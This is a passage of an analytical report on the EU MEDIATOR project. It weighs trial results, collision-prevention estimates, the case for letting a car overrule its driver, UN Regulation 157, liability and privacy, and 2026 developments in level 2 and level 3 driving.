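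CORDIS counts greater use of automation among the safety benefits the trials revealed. But Fiorentino and her co-authors treat it as a possible benefit, if driving with automation is safer than driving manually. None of the road trials measured whether it is safer.

### Taking control back

In the planned takeover in Linköping, the car reached the end of a rural road where Stand-By was available. The Mediator interface counted down to the takeover and gave the reason for it. With it, participants needed far fewer prompts than with the simpler interface and found the reason for taking over more obvious. They felt about equally safe and comfortable with both.

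This agrees with the findings in Turin, where people wanted to know about a takeover well in advance. But the Turin interface used a voice, sounds, lights, a vibrating belt and an inflating cushion, which was too much at once. Some people did not understand that the numbers on the road display showed the time left in the current mode. The designers enlarged the icons and moved some elements before the Linköping study. Several participants in that study described the countdown as helpful, but others still missed it or could not interpret it.

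In the sudden-failure test, Continuous Mediation switched off without warning just before a roundabout. The Mediator interface beeped and displayed a message about degraded lane markings, while the simpler interface only beeped. Even with the Mediator interface, 32 people, about three-quarters of those with records, had to be told to switch to manual driving.

Drivers in a real car would probably grab the wheel instead of looking for a lever, so the count is weak evidence of how they would react. It does suggest that an explanation on a screen doesn't help much when drivers have no time to read it.

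Seven drivers in the Volvo repeatedly faced real takeovers on the same route. All seven found the time budgets reliable after two drives, and one used the countdown instead of a map to tell when a junction was coming. Fiorentino and colleagues compared the predicted times with the actual ones and found that most of the errors were small.

The Volvo trial also came closest to testing whether frequent switching is a problem. On the sixth drive, the system recommended automation even for very short stretches, so time budgets were short and takeover suggestions were frequent. Drivers tended to look at the system's display more often than on their other drives. Differences between the stages of the trial were not quite statistically significant over the whole route (*p* = 0.056) and were further from significance on the motorway. Each person made only one such drive, so this is at most weak evidence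 that frequent changes demand more attention.

The drivers glanced at the display an average of 232 times a drive in the first four drives and 154 times in the last four. Fiorentino and her co-authors suggest that the drivers had learned to rely on the sounds. But all seven drove the versions of the system in the same order, and the last four drives added distraction warnings, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of growing familiarity with the car and the road.

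### Did drivers know what they had to do?

With the Mediator interface, participants in Linköping felt better informed about when their responsibilities would change, which is what the time budget is for. Fiorentino and colleagues also tested what participants knew, using a questionnaire to ask whether, in each driving mode, they had to watch the road or be ready to take control, and whether they could read a book, answer emails or sleep.

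The Mediator interface made no significant difference to the number of correct answers, which is disappointing for a design built around mode awareness. Under both interfaces, people made more mistakes about Stand-By and Time to Sleep than about manual driving. The two modes were new to everyone, and an hour's experience may not be enough to learn them. But misunderstanding these modes could lead a driver to be asleep when they need to be awake.

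The steering-wheel lights had mixed results too. People in Turin thought the lights were hard to see in daylight and might be annoying at night. After the designers adjusted the brightness, 12 people in Linköping used the lights to tell which mode was active, though some found the colours abstract. Van Grondelle and colleagues describe the lights, together with sounds, vibration and messages, as an effective way to communicate a transfer of control, a description that fits the Linköping results better than the earlier ones from Turin.

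### Usability and acceptance

The trials measured opinions with standard questionnaires, including the System Usability Scale, which runs from 0 to 100.

| | Usability (0 to 100) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemnitz simulator | 85 | 5.5 |
| Turin | 76 | 5.9 |
| Linköping | 73 | 5 |

These scores are good, but they may be weak evidence about the Mediator system itself. Of the three studies, only the Linköping one shows this, because a simpler interface tested there scored about as well. People rated each one after driving with it, and the two did not differ significantly overall in usability, trust, acceptance, workload or willingness to buy.

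The Mediator interface did better when people compared it directly with the simpler one. Of those who answered, 71% would rather buy it, 66% trusted it more and 57% thought it safer, while 20% thought the simpler one safer. The margin was smallest for ease of learning and use, at 49% to 36%. Fiorentino and her co-authors suggest that when people rated each interface separately, their ratings varied too much from person to person to reveal a real preference in a sample of this size.

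Age explains part of the puzzle. In the statistical model for usability, the Mediator interface's advantage in points was

23.4 − 0.63 × age

If age entered the model in years, the advantage disappears at about 37 and becomes a disadvantage above that age. The participants' average age was 40, so the preferences of younger and older people roughly cancelled out. Older people also found the Mediator interface more demanding. The researchers think its unfamiliar lights and the information spread over several screens may have been harder for them to follow.

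The Chemnitz study does not confirm this. Its participants were aged 19 to 75, and the older groups rated the system slightly more favourably. Borowsky and colleagues take that as a first sign that the design suits all ages. The contradiction could come from the equipment in the Linköping car, which participants of all ages described as crude and poorly integrated.

In Chemnitz, 88% of participants intended to use the system in a future car, and 86% expected it to make roads safer, though the second figure reflects their opinion rather than measured safety. Participants also preferred automated driving with the Mediator system to manual driving without it, but this comparison changes both the automation and the Mediator system. People who enjoy being driven through a traffic jam might have liked the automation just as much without a system to assess their fitness.

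### How many collisions could it prevent?

CORDIS reports that the Mediator system could have prevented 17,738 rear-end collisions outside towns in Germany in 2019 and 13,012 in 2020. Both numbers assume that the system is 50% effective. If *N* is the number of collisions it could in principle affect and *e* is its effectiveness, the simplest calculation is

collisions prevented = *e* × *N*

The published figures then imply an *N* of 35,476 for 2019 and 26,024 for 2020. The benefit falls by 27% between the two years only because there were fewer such collisions to prevent. It is also proportional to the assumed effectiveness.

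| Assumed effectiveness | Prevented in 2019 | Prevented in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,548 | 2,602 |
| 25% | 8,869 | 6,506 |
| 50% | 17,738 | 13,012 |
| 75% | 26,607 | 19,518 |

The total would be even smaller if only some cars had the system. If the published figures assume that every car has it, fitting it to the cars involved in a tenth of these collisions would have prevented about 1,800 of them in 2019.

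The estimates of economic benefit are even less certain. CORDIS puts the financial benefit at between 0.003% and 0.26% of gross domestic product, depending on the country, and the benefit from avoided injuries at between about 0.01% and 0.2%. For an economy of €1 trillion, the financial benefit would be between €30 million and €2.6 billion.

The road trials offer little support for an effectiveness of 50%. They did not measure collisions, and their best safety result was the reduction in distraction. CORDIS cites an estimate that distraction plays a part in 5 to 25% of crashes in Europe. If a 40% cut in distracted time prevented 40% of those crashes, it would prevent 2 to 10% of all crashes. That would be roughly 700 to 3,500 of Germany's rear-end collisions in 2019.

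This calculation is rough. Distraction may play a larger part in rear-end collisions than in other crashes, and the system might prevent some collisions in other ways, such as by giving control to the automation when a driver is tired. But the calculation assumes that a two-second improvement among 27 people who were not driving would apply to all drivers.

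## Authority, responsibility and the rules for cars on sale

MEDIATOR's trials did not test what happens when the driver and the car disagree about who should drive. A system that gives control to the fitter of the two needs a way to settle such disagreements. Whether it may overrule the driver depends on both safety and law, and vehicle rules so far allow much less than the mediating approach would need.

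### Advising, offering, taking and refusing

A car that judges its driver unfit can respond in several ways, which differ in how much choice they leave the driver.

| The car's response | Example | What the Mediator system did |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Warns a distracted driver or suggests a rest | Did this in the trials |
| Offers | Suggests a handover when a text message arrives | Did this in the trials |
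| Takes control | Switches to automation without the driver's agreement | Had this in its design, but no road trial tested it on a person who was driving unfit |
| Refuses to return control | Keeps driving although the driver wants to steer | Had a gear lever that resisted unwise choices, but left manual driving available |

*Overview of MEDIATOR recommendations legal and regulatory aspects* (Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that proposes handovers and starts corrective actions. This description fits the trials better than the project's broader claim that the system decides who drives. In the trials, the system mostly gave drivers advice and offered handovers, which requires no change in who has the final say.

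### The case for letting the car act

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* that safety sometimes requires the machine to take authority without the driver's approval. They consider two kinds of driver mistake: failing to do something necessary, such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply, and starting something dangerous, such as moving into the path of a faster car.

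For the braking case, let *D* be the probability that the system recognises the danger, *N* the probability that it notices the driver is not braking, and *r* the probability that a warned driver brakes in time. If the system's two judgements fail independently, the probability of preventing the accident is

with a warning: *D* × *N* × *r*

with automatic braking: *D* × *N*

Since *r* cannot exceed 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning. With assumed values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.7, a warning prevents 65% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 93%.

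Warnings and automatic braking are equally likely to come at the wrong moment, but a needless warning annoys the driver, while needless emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision. This difference matters a great deal because real emergencies are rare. Suppose that in a million moments when the driver is not braking, ten are dangerous, and that the system mistakes one safe moment in 10,000 for a dangerous one. Compared with warnings, automatic braking would prevent about three more accidents and cause about 100 needless stops or jolts. It would be worthwhile only if each needless stop or jolt did less than about a thirty-fifth of the harm of an accident.

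For the lane change, Inagaki and Sheridan compare a warning with two ways of resisting the driver. Soft protection stiffens the steering wheel, but the driver can still push through. Hard protection ignores the driver's steering for a while. It prevents the most accidents, but if the system is wrong, the driver cannot make a safe lane change.

Inagaki and two colleagues had earlier tested these responses in a driving simulator, using a computer that never made mistakes. Drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection, even though it prevented accidents that warnings did not. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people welcome a machine that does what they failed to do but resent one that stops them doing what they want. They recommend letting the driver take authority back.

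Taking control from a driver who has nodded off is like the braking case, because the driver is failing to act. A tired driver who wants to keep driving would experience the same transfer, or any refusal to return control, as a prohibition.

The argument supports emergency action much better than it supports mediation in general. The interventions in Inagaki and Sheridan's examples last a few seconds and respond to a danger that already exists. A mediating system might take control for half an hour because a tired driver could miss a danger later, and it would rely on fatigue estimates that are wrong far more often than once in 10,000 times.

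### The case for the driver's final authority

The driver may notice a danger that the automation has missed, as in MEDIATOR's role-playing scene with the hidden cyclist. A car that could overrule its driver would lose this safeguard.

Another argument rests on responsibility. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to "in all circumstances have his vehicle under control". Inagaki and Sheridan observe that if this means the human must always be in control, even automatic emergency braking is prohibited. The designers of HAVEit, the earlier European project, let drivers override the automation even in emergencies too sudden for a human to handle, because the law at the time required it.

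A broader version of the argument allows the automation to overrule the driver sometimes. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026) starts from the principle that people should keep some control over artificial systems, and responsibility for them, even when the systems act autonomously. Governments, regulators, manufacturers and drivers can share that control. The automation should act on human reasons, and should transfer control properly when conditions no longer allow this. A rule that lets a car stop when its driver loses consciousness could satisfy the principle if people made the rule and took responsibility for it.

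The case for giving the driver final authority is therefore weakest when the driver is unconscious, since there is no decision to respect, and strongest when an alert driver steers around an obstacle. The hard case is a drowsy driver who insists on driving. Soft protection seems most defensible here, because it lets a driver with a good reason override the automation but prevents an override by just leaning on the wheel. Current rules for level 3 cars include a version of it.

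### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on motorway-like roads without the driver having to watch. United Nations treaty records show that the regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows speeds up to 130 km/h, but the system may run above 60 km/h only in cars that can change lanes by themselves to reach a safe stopping place.

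Several clauses already make the driver's state count.

| Situation | What the car checks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The driver switches the system on | Whether the driver is seated, belted and available | The system stays off if any of these fails |
| The system is driving | Whether the driver is still available | If not, a warning and then a takeover request |
| The driver takes hold of the wheel after a takeover request | Whether the driver is attentive | If not, holding the wheel does not switch the system off |
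| The driver steers against the system | Whether the driver is attentive | The force and duration needed to override vary |

A driver counts as "available" if at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, conscious head movement or use of the controls, have been detected in the last 30 seconds. A driver counts as "attentive" if they are looking at the mirrors or mainly at the road, or if their head movements are mainly directed at driving.

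Neither definition is the same as fitness to drive. A driver absorbed in a film can count as available, and a driver who has slept only three hours but keeps their eyes on the road can pass both tests.

The regulation also specifies what happens if the driver does not respond. The next table covers the case where a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h and the manufacturer uses the longest delays allowed before the takeover request and the shortest allowed after it.

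| Seconds since the last sign of availability | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 | The car counts the driver as unavailable and gives a distinctive warning |
| 45 | It issues a takeover request |
| 49 | It makes the request more urgent and adds vibration or another signal the driver can feel |
| 55 | It may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop |
| 64 | It stands still, if it brakes at 4 m/s² |

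The car covers about 2 km in the first 55 seconds, with the automation driving throughout. If the car or the system fails severely, the stopping manoeuvre may begin at once. The car must choose the stopping place that minimises risk, which might be the hard shoulder, or its own lane if it cannot change lanes. It then keeps its hazard lights on, and the driver cannot switch the system on again until the engine is restarted. These clauses do not prevent a driver who wakes up from driving away manually.

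Before a motorway exit or another limit known in advance, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before the limit if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres during a ten-second wait and another 163 metres while braking, so the request must come at least about 520 metres before the exit. This calculation is the same whether the driver is fresh or drowsy, whereas a mediating system would make the request earlier for a drowsy driver.

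The regulation conflicts most sharply with mediation when only the automation is fit to drive. Under mediation the automation should then drive, but the regulation requires it to ask the driver it has just judged unavailable to take over, and to stop if the driver doesn't respond. This is because the driver is the fallback at level 3. For the same reason, the system may start only after a deliberate action by an available driver, so a car could not use it to take over from someone who has fallen asleep while steering. The car could still offer it to a distracted or mildly tired driver, but it could start only if the driver accepted.

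The rules on when a car may refuse to return control are nearly as strict. A driver holding the wheel can switch the system off with its dedicated control or by steering firmly enough. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay the switch-off until the collision risk has passed. It may also weaken or suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. The car may therefore override its driver for a few seconds, but no general clause lets it keep control for the rest of the trip because the driver is tired.

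Under the regulation, when automated lane keeping switches off, the car may not automatically activate another function that continuously steers or controls speed. The Mediator system's step down from Stand-By to Continuous Mediation, with lane keeping still on, would therefore need the driver to activate the lane keeping. The regulation does allow corrective steering that fades out while the driver gets used to the task. Lv and colleagues' cap on an unready driver's share of the steering goes further, and would be hard to reconcile with a driver's right to override.

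### Who answers for a crash

Approval rules set out what a car must do, while national law largely determines who pays when something goes wrong. UN Regulation 157 requires the active system to perform the driving task instead of the driver, but leaves the rules on drivers' behaviour to each country.

Responsibility is clearer at level 2. Under the UN rules on driver control assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, these systems support but never replace the driver, so the driver remains responsible for control.

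This makes it awkward for a level 2 car to take control from an unfit driver. Suppose a camera detects drowsiness and the car automatically switches on lane centring and cruise control. The driver remains responsible for supervising them, even though they were switched on because the system classified the driver as unfit to drive. If the car then steers into a barrier, the driver is responsible despite having neither chosen the transfer nor been able to correct it. The principle that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability implies that the manufacturer should answer for at least part of the harm.

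At level 3 or 4, the case against the manufacturer would be even stronger, because its system would have both taken control from the driver and driven the car. The driver might share the blame if they had made the transfer necessary by setting out exhausted or drunk.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a driver crashes after the monitoring system has wrongly judged them fit and control has returned to them, because the driver was steering but the system made the first error. Much would depend on whether the car requested the takeover or the driver demanded it. A driver who obeys a takeover request has some reason to assume that the system has assessed them as ready, while one who overrides repeated fatigue warnings has much less of an excuse. If the driver refused an offer to hand control to the car before crashing, that refusal could also become evidence against them, even if the offer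 was a false alarm.

Liability rules would affect how the system behaves. A manufacturer that was liable for every driver wrongly judged fit could protect itself by setting the fitness threshold so high that the car kept stopping. If the driver were always liable, the manufacturer would have less reason to improve the monitoring. Shared liability looks more sensible than either, but it requires a reliable record of the car's estimates and its messages to the driver.

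Researchers have mostly left questions of authority and responsibility open. Wang and colleagues note that most work on shared control covers who may control the car, but not how that relates to ability and responsibility. Fiorentino and colleagues observed in 2023 that legislation focused on the driver or operator because only humans could be held responsible. Experts they surveyed asked for clear roles for carmakers, suppliers and drivers, but the MEDIATOR project left liability to a separate roadmap.

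### Privacy and the claim to an explanation

A mediating car would monitor the driver's face throughout the trip to infer how tired they are, and perhaps whether they are ill. An insurer, an employer or the police might want that information. In MEDIATOR's trials, participants signed consent forms and the project partners stored the data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Consent is a weaker safeguard for a delivery driver whose employer owns the van, or for someone who borrows a car.

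Fiorentino and colleagues recommend ways to develop these systems with less personal data. Developers could calibrate cameras on artificially generated images. They could also use federated learning, in which each car learns from its own recordings and sends out only the results, which are then combined with those from other cars. Secure computing environments could keep even the administrators of a cloud service from reading the data. Some of the surveyed experts wanted to loosen privacy rules instead, so that developers could calibrate their algorithms better.

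These techniques protect the data used to train a system, but they do not determine who may read the record of a particular trip, where protecting privacy conflicts with establishing liability. UN Regulation 157 requires a working data store from which investigators can determine how the system and the driver interacted. To judge a disputed transfer of control, they would also need the fitness estimate and the reason for it. A car could keep these for a short period around each transfer without keeping the video. This would limit the intrusion on privacy, but a wrong estimate would be harder to detect without the video.

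The driver needs an explanation both during the trip and afterwards. During the trip, a few words such as "heavy rain ahead" are enough, and the Mediator interface gave reasons like this. Afterwards, a driver who wants to contest the car's judgement needs evidence that can be checked. A fitness score of 1 out of 3 doesn't provide that, but a record that the driver's eyes were closed for four seconds at a given time does. Fiorentino and colleagues recommend that the automation's decisions be explainable, and the case for this is at least as strong when the decision is about a person.

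### The 2026 rules in Europe and China

Since July 2026, the EU's General Safety Regulation has required a distraction warning in all new cars, so even those with little automation now have basic driver monitoring. The car only has to warn a driver who looks away for too long, and does not have to compare the driver with the automation or offer a handover.

China has gone further for cars that drive themselves, and will require level 3 systems to monitor the driver's ability to take over. 蔺 (2026), in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*, reports that the industry ministry published the mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 4 August and that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard covers level 3 and level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles, except automated parking.

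Under the standard, the automation must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. Because the comparison is with an ideal driver, the result does not change when the actual driver gets tired. Manufacturers must also tell users the system's level, its limits and when their own role changes. Independent laboratories will test the systems in simulation, on tracks and on roads. The economist Pan Helin told the newspaper that companies will need to be able to take responsibility for accidents during automated driving.

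The Chinese monitoring requirement will add little to the European one if blinking and head movements are enough to pass the tests.

### What MEDIATOR recommended to policymakers

Fiorentino and colleagues made 18 recommendations: eight on detecting the driver's state, three on interfaces, three on automation and four on testing. The most relevant to mediation are these:

- Standardise what driver monitoring does, because drivers cannot tell whether a given car detects sleep, drowsiness or distraction.
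- Set minimum levels of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, and validate each stage separately, from the sensor to the warning.
- Predict a driver's impairment as well as detecting it.
- Let the driver's state change the timing of safety systems, so that emergency braking acts earlier when a driver looks away near a pedestrian and later when the driver is attentive.
- Develop international standards for interfaces, including their colours.
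- Harmonise the rules for testing automated cars on European roads.

The first recommendation comes with a warning that drivers are likely to treat the monitor as permission to stop paying attention, for example by texting until the car alerts them. Standard features would make the car more predictable, but would also make it easier for drivers to learn how long they can look away.

None of the 18 proposes a right to take control from a driver or to withhold it. They would improve the estimates that mediation needs but would not resolve the question of authority.

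The recommendations draw on a survey of MEDIATOR's own participants and a web survey with 33 responses from outside experts, about half of them from industry. Around 80% of the outside experts rated the Mediator system 4 or 5 out of 5 for relevance to EU safety goals, but the survey had first described its benefits. Their priorities for changing the rules are more informative than this rating. They ranked interface design and human factors first and driver monitoring second, ahead of the automation itself.

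### Level 2 and level 3 cars in late 2026

Level 2 is the automation most buyers can get, and manufacturers are extending it from motorways to city streets. According to 蔺, the consultancy CIC put the market penetration of these city systems in China at 11% in 2025 and expects it to reach 62% by 2030. Mercedes-Benz plans to launch hands-free level 2 driving in 2027 (Slovick, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz to Launch Hands-Free Automated Driving in 2027*).

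Japanese manufacturers use the label "Level 2++" for cars that do most of the driving with artificial intelligence. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Autohersteller wollen ab 2027 selbstfahrende Autos mit Level 2++ in Japan*, expects the first of these cars in the 2027 fiscal year. Toyota plans to offer the technology in private cars from 2028, with hands-off driving on ordinary roads, according to News On Japan's *Toyota Targets Autonomous Driving From 2028*. The label is not a level on the SAE scale. The plus signs describe how much the car can do, and the driver still has to supervise it.

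Most of the recent news about level 3 concerns permits and plans. China conditionally approved two level 3 models in 2025. Volkswagen obtained a test permit in Hefei in October 2026 and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). The permit covers road trials and data collection (Vimal, 2026, *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3 autonomous driving trials in China*).

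General Motors will introduce eyes-off driving on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and later extend it to other large models, according to *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026). Salisbury (2026) reports in *Volvo and NVIDIA expand partnership to advance automated driving* that the two companies are developing "eyes-off" and "mind-off" features for a future Volvo.

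Cars built to these rules contain several parts of a mediating system. The table compares the Mediator system with what UN Regulation 157 requires of a level 3 car.

| Part of mediation | Level 3 car under UN Regulation 157 | Mediator system |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the driver | Availability and attentiveness | Fatigue, distraction and discomfort |
| Monitoring the automation | Continuous self-checks | A fitness score with a forecast |
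| Notice of a known limit | Enough time to stop before it | A time budget and a countdown |
| Offering automation to a less fit driver | Not required | Yes |
| Choosing who drives from both estimates | Not required | Yes, in the design |

A level 2 car with a distraction warning only monitors and advises the driver. Manufacturers may add more than the rules demand. NVIDIA advertises that driver monitoring in its DRIVE AV software detects drowsiness and distraction and ensures "safer handoffs between driver and vehicle". This links the driver's state to transfers of control, which is close to mediation, but a car could do it by checking that the driver is looking up before it hands over control.

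Nvidia has also patented a system that is closer to a forced handover. Nebula's *Nvidia patents car system that takes over driving if you look away* summarises US patent 12,807,092 as a system that uses cameras and deep learning to track the driver's position, gestures and posture, and takes over when the driver is inattentive. The patent is evidence that a major supplier finds the idea worth protecting, but not that the system works or that Nvidia will sell it. Its legal scope depends on its claims, which may be narrower than Nebula's headline. A car that started automated lane keeping whenever the driver looked away would not comply with UN Regulation 157, which requires the driver to switch the system on deliberately.
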